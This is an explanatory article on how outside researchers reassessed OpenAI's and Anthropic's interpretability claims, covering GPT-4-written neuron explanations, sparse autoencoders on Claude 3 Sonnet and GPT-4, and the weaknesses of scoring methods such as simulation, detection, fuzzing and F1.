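# Outside reassessments of frontier developers' interpretability claims

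## What OpenAI and Anthropic claimed to have found inside language models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability break a trained neural network into parts, work out what each part does, and try to use this to explain the network's behaviour. Many hope the work will help with safety, because signs that a language model is deceiving its users might appear in its internal state even if they don't appear in its answers.

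Between May 2023 and June 2024, OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, published four prominent interpretability results. OpenAI began with single neurons and supplied a written explanation for each. Anthropic, and then OpenAI, moved on to "features", which their researchers extracted with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. People outside the company that made each claim have since checked much of this work. Understanding their checks requires knowing exactly what the companies claimed, because the detailed claims were often more modest than the headlines.

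### Explaining neurons one at a time

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network computes long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and turns the last list into a probability for each possible next token. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. A neuron is one unit of a layer, and its activation is a single number for each token. In the simplest design, the neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. So a neuron is off for some tokens and on, at varying strengths, for others. A person can look through the tokens where it is on and guess what they have in common.

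In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 model. They scored each description by how well a model that saw only the description could predict the neuron's activations. OpenAI announced in May 2023 that more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, about a third of one per cent of the total.

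In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that the "vast majority of our explanations score poorly" and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did, and the technique worked less well on larger models. *Automated Interpretability*, a summary by the Bau lab, a university research group, puts the average score for neurons in layer 10 at 0.147.

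OpenAI also acknowledged a limitation more important than the low scores, which is that describing when a neuron activates doesn't establish what it does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which could signal that the next word needs a capital letter or be part of a sentence counter. The explanation would be the same in either case. The explanations describe correlations in sampled text, so even a high-scoring one could fail on an unfamiliar kind of text. With these caveats, OpenAI claimed in May 2023 that a model can write and grade explanations at scale and that the scores can be improved, but it did not claim to have understood GPT-2.

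### Superposition

Language models are hard to interpret partly because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, October 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that activates on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. No short sentence describes this neuron well. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit that responds to only one thing monosemantic. *NeuronScope* (2026) objects that methods requiring a single description per neuron produce vague generalisations.

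Bricken and colleagues suspect that single neurons are hard to interpret mainly because of superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A feature is a property or concept that the model represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script", and a direction is a particular mixture of neurons. For example, a flat sheet of paper has two dimensions, so only two directions on it can be at right angles, but one can draw three arrows at 120 degrees to each other and assign a feature to each. If only one feature is present at a time, the direction of the activations identifies it. If all three are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel out and the information is lost. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles, so a model could represent far more features than it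 has neurons, as long as few of them are present at once. Under this hypothesis, each neuron would respond a little to many features.

Superposition is not the only reason a neuron might respond to several kinds of context. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that is either on or off, and four kinds of context that are equally common and never overlap, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model gets that token right every time but otherwise has to guess among three, for an average loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two kinds of context, even though nothing is in superposition.

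The superposition hypothesis also had less support in 2024 than its popularity might suggest. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) say they are fairly persuaded that superposition is a useful theory, but that it "still isn't that tested".

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a model does store features as overlapping directions, one can try to recover the directions from the activations. Methods that describe each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set go by the name of dictionary learning, and they are decades older than language models. The sparse autoencoder is a cheap version that copes with billions of examples. It is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations after squeezing them through a layer in which only a few units may be on. In formulas:

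z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the vector of d activations that the language model produces for one token. The encoder matrix W_enc turns x into a much longer vector z with n entries. Each entry is the activation of one latent, a hidden unit of the autoencoder. The decoder matrix W_dec turns z back into x̂, the attempted copy of x. Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one latent, the vector that the latent adds to the copy when it is active. The autoencoder also learns the constants b_enc and b_dec. Some published versions subtract a constant from x before encoding, which is equivalent to using a different b_enc.

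There are two common ways to keep most latents off. In Anthropic's papers f is the ReLU rule from above, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The left-hand term is the squared error of the copy. The right-hand term adds a penalty of λ for every unit of activation, so the autoencoder does best with few active latents. Making every zᵢ tiny and every decoder direction huge would reduce this penalty without changing the copy. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each zᵢ in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. The penalty also pulls all activations towards zero, including those that should be large, which Templeton and colleagues believe does significant harm. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the paper behind OpenAI's GPT-4 result. Their f keeps the k largest latents for each token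 and sets the rest to zero (the TopK rule), and training minimises the squared error alone.

A standard measure of the copy's quality is explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation vector. A perfect copy gets 1. An autoencoder that outputs the average every time gets 0.

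None of these formulas includes a term for meaning or for what the model does next. The companies' papers often call the autoencoder's units, or latents, "features", but it takes further argument to show that a latent represents a feature of the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited latents and k = 1 could give every possible activation vector its own latent. It would reproduce the activations perfectly and be as sparse as the rule allows, but it would have no structure worth studying.

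### From a one-layer model to Claude and GPT-4

Anthropic first reported success with the method in October 2023, on a very simple language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on 8 billion samples of the layer's activations and concentrated on one with 4,096 latents. Anthropic announced that they had decomposed the layer into more than 4,000 features that separately represent DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and so on. That count is generous, because 168 of the 4,096 latents never activated on 100 million examples, and another 292 activated on fewer than one in a million and behaved oddly. The paper excludes both groups from its analysis of interpretability, leaving 3,636.

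The best evidence in the paper comes from detailed study of a few latents, which Bricken and colleagues say they picked because they were easy to analyse. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data, but 81% of the tokens on which one latent activates, and 98% of those on which it activates strongly. When the researchers turned that latent off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. This second test is stronger evidence than the first because the autoencoder is not trained on the model's output and so cannot have been fitted to it.

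Anthropic relied on scoring to assess the typical latent. The announcement mentions "a blinded human evaluator"; the paper names him as Adam Jermyn, one of its authors, who scored samples from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis, and the median sample from a latent scored 12, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Explanations written and tested by Claude also indicated that latents were more interpretable than neurons. The gap in the human scores is wide, and blinding guards against favouritism, but the scores are one insider's judgement of a small sample.

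In the announcement, Anthropic also called the features "largely universal between different models". The main evidence was a second one-layer model with the same design and dataset but a different random seed (the number that fixes the starting point of a training run). For each latent, the researchers looked for the closest match in the second model's dictionary. The median correlation between matches was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. They had also noticed similar features in other groups' published work. In the paper, the researchers call the two-model comparison the most minimal version of universality one could hope for, but Anthropic left this qualification out of the announcement. Anthropic nonetheless concluded that the next big obstacle to interpreting large models was now "engineering rather than science".

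Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model then in public use. They used activations from the middle of the network's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the latents in the largest autoencoder were dead, which left about 12 million. In its May 2024 announcement, Anthropic said it had "identified how millions of concepts are represented" in the model and called the work the "first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model".

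One latent activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and Greek, and on photographs of it, even though the autoencoder trained on text alone. Another activates on bugs in code in several programming languages but not on typing errors in English prose. To test what the latents do, the researchers used steering, which means raising or lowering a latent's activation while the model writes. With the bridge latent held at ten times its maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The announcement said such changes show that the features "causally shape the model's behavior". They show that the decoder direction has a related effect, but ten times the maximum is above any activation the researchers had seen on ordinary text, so the test is weaker evidence of the latent's role in normal use.

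In an experiment closer to that normal use, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a sentence asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and switched off active latents one by one. The latents that mattered most for the answer "Sacramento" were those for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Only three of the ten most strongly active latents were among the ten that mattered most. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

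The evidence for "millions of concepts" came from small samples of latents. In a comparison of 100 randomly chosen latents with 100 neurons, another Claude model wrote and tested the explanations, and the latents did better on average. The researchers also checked four hand-picked latents for specificity, meaning whether the concept is present when the latent is active, and got good results at high activation. They found it too hard to check rigorously whether a latent activates whenever its concept is present. The dictionary was also incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough on request, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. They thought it likely that the full set of features was orders of magnitude larger than the set they had found, and that finding every feature with current methods would take far more computing power than training Sonnet had.

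OpenAI followed on 6 June 2024 with an autoencoder of 16 million latents on GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens of activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. Gao and colleagues had largely solved the problem of dead latents. Only 7% were dead, so OpenAI's dictionary had more working latents than Anthropic's nominally larger one. OpenAI's public wording was more cautious than Anthropic's. *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) describes "16 million oft-interpretable patterns" and warns that many of them activate with no clear pattern or on things unrelated to the concept they usually seem to encode. OpenAI also said it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid. The paper lists as a limitation that its text samples were only 64 tokens long, which may be too short for GPT-4's more interesting behaviour to appear.

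### Three questions for an outsider

An outsider can ask of any of these claims whether the result replicates, whether the measure of success captures the right thing, and whether the finding is useful. A claim can meet one of these tests and fail another, and much confusion about sparse autoencoders comes from treating the three as one.

Outsiders can most easily repeat the work when the companies have published their materials. OpenAI released its GPT-2 explanations with the code for writing and scoring them, and later a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, so anyone can test those explanations on new sentences. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the Claude 3 Sonnet experiments, because the model is proprietary, and Anthropic did not report its size. Outsiders can instead apply the published method to a model whose weights are public. Success there is good evidence for the method,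 but a failure is harder to interpret because Anthropic could fairly reply that the other model was smaller or the training run was worse.

The companies themselves acknowledge that their measures are a weak point. Bricken and colleagues set a sensible standard for a good dictionary. A person should be able to say when each latent activates and how it affects the output, these two descriptions should agree, and the latents together should explain much of what the layer does. They spent quite some time looking for a single number to track progress but found nothing satisfactory. Templeton and colleagues list an "Inability to Evaluate" among their limitations because they optimise a mix of accurate reconstruction and sparsity, which is only a proxy for interpretability.

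Two figures in OpenAI's paper show how much the choice of measure matters. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at the chosen layer with the autoencoder's copy and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The autoencoder avoided 98.2% of the damage caused by setting the activations to zero, a common baseline. But the patched GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the original's computing power. Gao and colleagues prefer the second measure because zeroing the activations is so destructive that even a poor copy looks good by comparison.

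The OpenAI researchers were just as critical of the score their company had used for neurons in 2023. They thought it rewarded explanations for covering the cases where a neuron activates but did too little to penalize those that were too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), published a few months after OpenAI's announcement, had already found that the explanations were far from faithful, even for the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had rated as well explained.

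A latent that turns up in every training run and has a sound explanation may still have little practical value if an easier method does the same job. The obvious alternative is the linear probe, a direction in the activations that researchers derive from labelled examples of a concept. In a few comparisons, Templeton and colleagues built probes from the same handful of examples that had led them to a latent, and in most cases the probes failed to steer the model where the latent had succeeded. But probes are at a disadvantage with so few examples, and the researchers left open whether the latents' advantage would prove compelling. They had not rigorously compared latents with other ways of steering. Both companies give safety as the reason for this research, but Templeton and colleagues wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", only that many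 seem plausibly so.

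## How an automated explanation is scored, and what the score can miss

OpenAI and Anthropic both used scores to judge automated explanations, but an explanation can score close to 1 and still be wrong about half the cases it describes. This is due more to the choice of text used for scoring than to GPT-4.

### Explain, simulate, correlate

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that OpenAI ran 60,000 random text excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and picked the five with the highest activations for each neuron. (*Automated Interpretability* gives the figures as 50,000 excerpts and the top 20.) GPT-4 then received those excerpts as a list, with one token and its activation per line, and wrote a short explanation of the neuron.

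In the next step, which OpenAI calls simulation, GPT-4 received the explanation and some new excerpts without their activations. It predicted an activation for each token. The explanation's score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[ Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² ]

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, ā and s̄ are their averages, and the sums run over all tokens in all the scoring excerpts. The value of r is 1 if the simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the real ones, and 0 if the two have no linear relation.

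OpenAI scored each explanation on ten excerpts, five containing the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random, a mixture known as top-and-random sampling. The top activations are included because most neurons are off most of the time, so a handful of random excerpts might not contain a single activation, leaving nothing to correlate.

OpenAI also had a more demanding test, called ablation scoring. The researchers replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 ran, and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. They compared this with the change caused by fixing the neuron at its average activation. An explanation scores 1 if the simulated activations leave the model's output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than the average activation. This can test what the neuron does as well as when it activates, but it takes a lot of compute. OpenAI mostly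 used the correlation score, after finding it a reasonable proxy.

### A perfect score for a half-wrong explanation

The audit in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* includes a simple example of how the correlation goes wrong. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and GPT-4 explains it as "2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation predicts is false, but the score can reflect this only if "2001" appears in the scoring excerpts. If 0.1% of excerpts in the corpus contain "2001", the probability that at least one of five random excerpts does is

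1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200. The other 199 times, a simulator that follows the explanation faithfully will match the real activations on every token, and the explanation will get a perfect score.

Even in the one draw in 200 that includes the error, the score falls only slightly. Suppose the neuron is either on or off, and there are ten excerpts of 64 tokens, with "2000" once in each of the five top excerpts and a single "2001" among the random ones. The simulated neuron activates on six of the 640 tokens and the real one on five, so their correlation, r, is 0.91. The score would fall below OpenAI's threshold of 0.8 only if the random excerpts contained at least three "2001"s.

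The example is slightly unfair to OpenAI, because a text that mentions 2000 is more likely than most to mention 2001, so the top excerpts might sometimes expose the mistake. But sampling a few more excerpts wouldn't solve the general problem. It would take almost 700 random excerpts to have an even chance of including one "2001".

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI found that they could raise scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and then revising the explanation based on the neuron's activations on them. This was a partial remedy for a problem that OpenAI's researchers later criticised, which is that the score is too lenient on broad explanations. The method is a sensible way to find errors like "2001", but fixing that particular error would barely raise the usual score, since the uncorrected explanation already scores perfectly 99.5% of the time.

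Top excerpts can also make an explanation too narrow. Oikarinen and Weng report in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect. The inputs that produce lower activations are often very different from the top ones, which don't reliably predict them. An explanation that fits the top five excerpts perfectly may therefore describe a small and unrepresentative part of what the neuron does.

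### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation also takes a lot of compute, since the simulator has to make a prediction for every token. This is a much bigger problem for autoencoders with millions of latents than for a few hundred neurons. In July 2024 EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, proposed two scores that need less compute. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) then tested them at larger scale in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Both scores measure how well an explanation works as a classifier that separates text where a latent is active from text where it isn't.

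In detection, a language model reads the explanation and five excerpts, and labels each excerpt 1 if it fits the explanation or 0 if it doesn't. The model doesn't have to identify which token activates the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The latent is active on the marked tokens in some cases and not in others.

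Paulo and colleagues used 100 excerpts that activate the latent and 100 that don't. They took ten of the activating excerpts from each tenth of the activation range, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. This improves on OpenAI's sampling. One latent's explanation, written from its top-activating excerpts, described a buffer as something that separates or protects, and scored 0.74 on detection. An explanation written from the whole range added "buff" and the television character Buffy, and scored 0.93. But the wider sample can also produce a worse explanation. For a latent that responds to descriptions of food, the explanation from top excerpts scored 0.89, while the one from the whole range, a vague remark about prepositions and articles, scored 0.54.

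With equal numbers of each kind of excerpt, guessing gives 0.5 accuracy. Random explanations had a median of 0.51 on both tests. In a typical run on latents from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, real explanations had medians of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with the open model Llama 3.1 70B would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and $3,600 by the cheaper form of simulation. The cheaper form needs token probabilities that providers of the best closed models don't offer, and the alternative would cost $18,700.

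Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation, but they don't simply reproduce its scores. Across 800 explanations, simulation had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing but only 0.44 with detection. One latent activates on parts of web addresses, and its explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. A fuzzing scorer only has to recognize that the marked text is a web address, while a simulator has to predict which parts of the address activate the latent. When people rated 81 explanations, their ratings agreed most with fuzzing (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

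Paulo and colleagues proposed two further scores that rank excerpts instead of sorting them into two groups. Embedding scoring ranks excerpts by their similarity to the explanation, as measured by a small model. Surprisal scoring ranks them by how much the explanation helps a language model predict their text. Both rankings are graded by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen activating excerpt ranks higher than a randomly chosen non-activating one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0.5. For yes-or-no answers, the AUROC equals balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating excerpts.

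The "2000 and 2001" explanation would also score very well on detection. With 100 random non-activating excerpts, there is roughly a 10% chance that at least one contains "2001", and one mistake in 200 answers still leaves an accuracy of 0.995. A larger sample would not lower the expected balanced accuracy, which is 0.9995 at any sample size because the scorer will be right about all the activating excerpts and 99.9% of the others.

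Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random excerpts are too varied to show whether a latent responds to a word in general or only in a particular context. They suggest taking harder counterexamples from latents with similar decoder directions. EleutherAI had earlier asked a model to write ten sentences that fit each explanation. For a significant fraction of explanations, the sentences did not activate the latent. EleutherAI thought the writing model might be partly responsible for the failures, but one would also expect them if many explanations left out essential context.

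Scores can be too low as well as too high. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes Gemma produce words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Its detection score is 0.6. They therefore tested explanations of how latents affect the model's output. They measured how much more likely a scorer finds an explanation after reading text that the model wrote with the latent altered. On average, latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than those with high scores. So a low detection or fuzzing score doesn't show that a latent is meaningless.

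### Which measures notice a wrong explanation

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) offers a more general framework for understanding these errors. Each evaluation uses two lists of numbers, one for the neuron's activation on each input and one for whether the explanation's concept is present in that input. The score is some measure of how well the lists agree. The concept list may come from people, labelled data or a language model like OpenAI's simulator, and the inputs may be whole texts or single tokens. The researchers fit 19 earlier studies into this framework, so they could compare 18 measures while holding everything else fixed.

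They illustrate the problem with six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that activates only on the three pets. Recall, the share of the neuron's activations that the explanation covers, is 1 for "pet" but also for "animal". Precision, the share of the explanation's cases on which the neuron activates, is 1 for "pet" but also for "dog". Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the explanation by the number that do either. It is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal", so only the correct explanation gets the top score.

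Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. Both start with the correct concept labels for a neuron or other unit. The missing labels test deletes about half of the positive labels at random, which makes the concept too specific. The extra labels test adds wrong positive labels until there are about twice as many positives, which makes the concept too general. Either change should lower the score. To pass, a measure's score must fall by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of units in each test, both on real networks and in simulations with ideal neurons. In a separate experiment, they used units with known concepts and graded each measure from about 0 to 1 on how consistently it scored right explanations above wrong ones.

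| Measure | Missing labels, real units | Extra labels, real units | Known concepts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 | fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 | fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 | fails |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 | fails |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 | fails |
| Rank correlation, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% | 0.34 | fails |
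| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 | passes |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 | passes |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 | passes |

OpenAI uses the top-and-random correlation, and Oikarinen and colleagues list the top-and-random rank correlation as the measure in Anthropic's two papers. Both measures fail because of their sampling, since ordinary correlation on a uniform sample is the best measure in the table. In the example of the two years, if "2000" and "2001" are equally common, a uniform sample gives the half-wrong explanation a correlation of about 0.71, rather than almost certainly 1. But a uniform sample must be large to include enough rare activations. If a latent is active in one excerpt in 1,000, it takes about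 10,000 excerpts to see it active ten times.

Most of the measures that fail do so when the concept is rare. When units activate on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall passes the extra labels test in the idealised simulations. For rarer units, AUROC and accuracy hardly change when the explanation becomes too general. This could affect Anthropic's comparison of latents with neurons. Sparse autoencoders are trained so that latents activate rarely, so a measure that barely penalises overly broad explanations of rare units may give latents an advantage. That wouldn't explain the gap in Anthropic's blinded human scores, but it is a reason to put less weight on the automated scores.

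The sanity checks also have limits, because they deliberately corrupt correct labels, while a language model's predictions contain errors of many kinds. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing the checks as necessary but not sufficient, and warn that cosine similarity is very sensitive to a unit's average activation. When they repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories instead of random additions, the results were essentially the same.

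### The prompt and the luck of the draw

The score may also depend on details of the set-up that have nothing to do with the neuron, most obviously the prompt. OpenAI's format puts a number after every token, which makes the text long and hard to read. Lee and colleagues tried four simpler formats. The best, "Summary", shows the plain excerpt followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens, and cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959.

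With GPT-3.5 writing the explanations, the Summary prompt raised the average simulation score from 0.17 to 0.21. Five of the paper's authors also rated explanations without knowing which prompt had produced them, and their average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4, which OpenAI had used, both prompts had an average simulation score of 0.17 and an average rating of 4.4. OpenAI's prompt was therefore probably not the reason for the poor average scores in its work. The ratings are also generous, since they cover neurons from a group whose GPT-4 explanations had an average simulation score of about 0.23. People may therefore find an explanation convincing even when it predicts activations badly. Part of the gap between ratings and scores may come from the simulator, since Lee and colleagues had to use a version of GPT-3.5.

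Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that the choice of excerpts matters much more. They scored about 250 latents at a time on two open models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied the corpus, the random draw of activating excerpts, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. For each of these factors, they calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. It is near 1 if each latent keeps its score when the set-up changes and near 0 if the differences between latents are noise.

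Simulation scores were largely stable when the explanations were reworded (0.86 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus), but the figure fell to roughly zero on both when new excerpts were drawn from the same corpus. The ten latents with the best simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random selections would. Detection was the most stable score overall, but it also did badly on new draws (0.18 and 0.07). Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed (0.24 and 0.27), although Paulo and colleagues found that it agreed strongly with human ratings.

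Average scores were more stable than scores for individual latents. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four corpora, including Wikipedia and computer code. A claim about the average latent is therefore safer than a claim about a particular one. If neurons behave the same way, some of OpenAI's 1,000 well-explained neurons are on the list only because the sampled text happened to give their explanations high scores.

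A change of corpus is harder to interpret, because a latent for programming terms should behave differently on code and on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor stability even between two collections of general web text, where specialisation is a less plausible cause. The issue predates sparse autoencoders. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) cites *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) for the finding that explanations depend on the data used to find the top activations.

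### Good scores without the explanation

Chen tested how high a score is possible without using the explanation. OpenAI's published files list each neuron's top excerpts first. On a sample of 400 neurons, Chen tried a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts and none in the rest. The rule's predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. Chen picked the rule after looking at the data, which inflates its score. Still, the result shows that a score of around 0.2 is weak evidence for an explanation, because one can reach it knowing only which excerpts are the top ones.

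Fuzzing has a similar weakness in the scores stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring latents. The site's activating excerpts are 17 tokens long, and in a sample of 500 latents from GPT-2 small, 91% of these excerpts had their strongest activation at the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. The site doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from code. With randomly placed marks on the non-activating excerpts, the rule's accuracy fell to 0.880, and its advantage over the models was no longer statistically significant.

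The language models showed little sign of using this shortcut. In the few cases where the position of the mark pointed to the wrong answer, they rarely followed it. Chen also built a test without the positional clue, using excerpts cut at random points from ordinary text. On these excerpts, an open model with 8 billion parameters reached an average simulation score of 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The explanations carry information about when latents activate, but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

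## Testing OpenAI's neuron explanations on new sentences and by intervention

In September 2023, four months after OpenAI released its explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger, Karel D'Oosterlinck, Zhengxuan Wu and Christopher Potts of Stanford University published *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They examined whether an explanation holds for sentences written to test it and whether the neuron affects what the model writes next, neither of which a score on sampled text settles. They thanked two of the OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Henk Tillman, for discussing the method with them.

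### Sentences written to test an explanation

An explanation such as "years between 2000 and 2003" can't be right or wrong until someone decides what it covers. Huang and colleagues read it as a set of strings: "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", along with longer phrases such as "the year before 2002". The full set is infinite, so they tested a finite sample. They took the explanation as a claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on every string in the set and on no other string. Two numbers measure how close this claim is to the truth:

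precision = (strings that fit the explanation and activate the neuron) / (strings that fit the explanation)

recall = (strings that fit the explanation and activate the neuron) / (strings that activate the neuron)

The F1 score combines the two, and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers randomly selected 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons in OpenAI's files whose explanations scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and write a sentence using each one. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated each neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the text fit the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones. For explanations about spelling, they used a simple program instead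 of GPT-3.5, which is unreliable about spelling because it processes tokens rather than letters.

The explanations had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an average F1 of 0.56. The neurons didn't activate for more than a third of the strings that fitted their explanations, and half of the strings that activated them didn't fit. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00, so OpenAI's explanations carry information about their neurons. But the explanations tested were the best 0.6% of OpenAI's set, and Huang and colleagues thought it would be risky to rely on them for further work.

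The correlation between F1 and OpenAI's score was −0.1. Every neuron in the sample scored between 0.8 and 1, so this is weak evidence about whether the score is useful across its full range. It does suggest that a neuron scoring 0.95 is no more likely to have an accurate explanation than one scoring 0.82.

Oikarinen and colleagues later gave some support to Huang and colleagues' design. They found that F1 passes their sanity checks and OpenAI's score fails them, and they think this explains how the same explanations could do well on one measure and badly on the other. They also warn against tests that rely only on generated text, because such tests usually count every sentence not written for a concept as a negative example, even though some of those sentences contain the concept. Huang and colleagues avoided this by using generated sentences to measure precision and existing text to measure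 recall.

### Where the explanations went wrong

OpenAI's choice of scoring excerpts makes it easy for overly broad explanations to score highly. That accounts for low precision, but recall was even lower in this audit, meaning the explanations missed much of what activates the neurons.

Most of the missed strings were unrelated to the explanation but often had something in common with each other, as one would expect if the neurons are polysemantic and GPT-4 described only one of their meanings. Huang and colleagues also inspected 100 explanations with errors of this kind and found at least six neurons that activated on the opposite of the stated concept as well. GPT-4 had explained one of these neurons as responding to small or minor changes. The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed in a single adjective, such as "negligible" and "drastic", and the neuron's activations were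 similar for both. It presumably responds to the size of a change, whether large or small.

GPT-4's explanation for another neuron was "days of the week", which left out the role of the preceding word "on". The neuron also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and it tended not to activate on days of the week that didn't. Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, were more precise (0.78) than the rest (0.62).

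The test is harsh in some respects, since it counts any activation above zero, however weak. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on "2000" and 0.1 on "pizza". If the test contains one string of each kind, the explanation "the year 2000" has a recall of only 0.5, although it covers nearly all of the activation. Gao and colleagues acknowledged the same weakness in their own measures of precision and recall. OpenAI's claim was also narrower than the one tested. It said that explanations scoring 0.8 or more accounted, according to GPT-4, for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". That can be true even if the neuron activates weakly on many other things.

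The low recall still matters, however, because weaker activations account for most of a neuron's causal effect, as Oikarinen and Weng found.

The precision figure depends on which strings GPT-3.5 happened to list. One neuron with the explanation "color-related words" activated on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". A list counts each colour equally, while ordinary text mentions pink far more often than magenta, so a neuron that misses only rare colours would score better on ordinary text than on the list. A list is still better for testing whether the explanation is true, because random excerpts leave out rare cases.

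### Adding more neurons

Several neurons in a layer often have similar explanations, so Huang and colleagues also tested whether a group of them tracks a concept better than one neuron does. For each explanation, they trained one linear probe on the neurons with the most similar explanations and another on random neurons in a layer. Each probe uses a weighted sum of its neurons' activations to predict whether a string fits the explanation. They trained the probes on sentences outside the test set.

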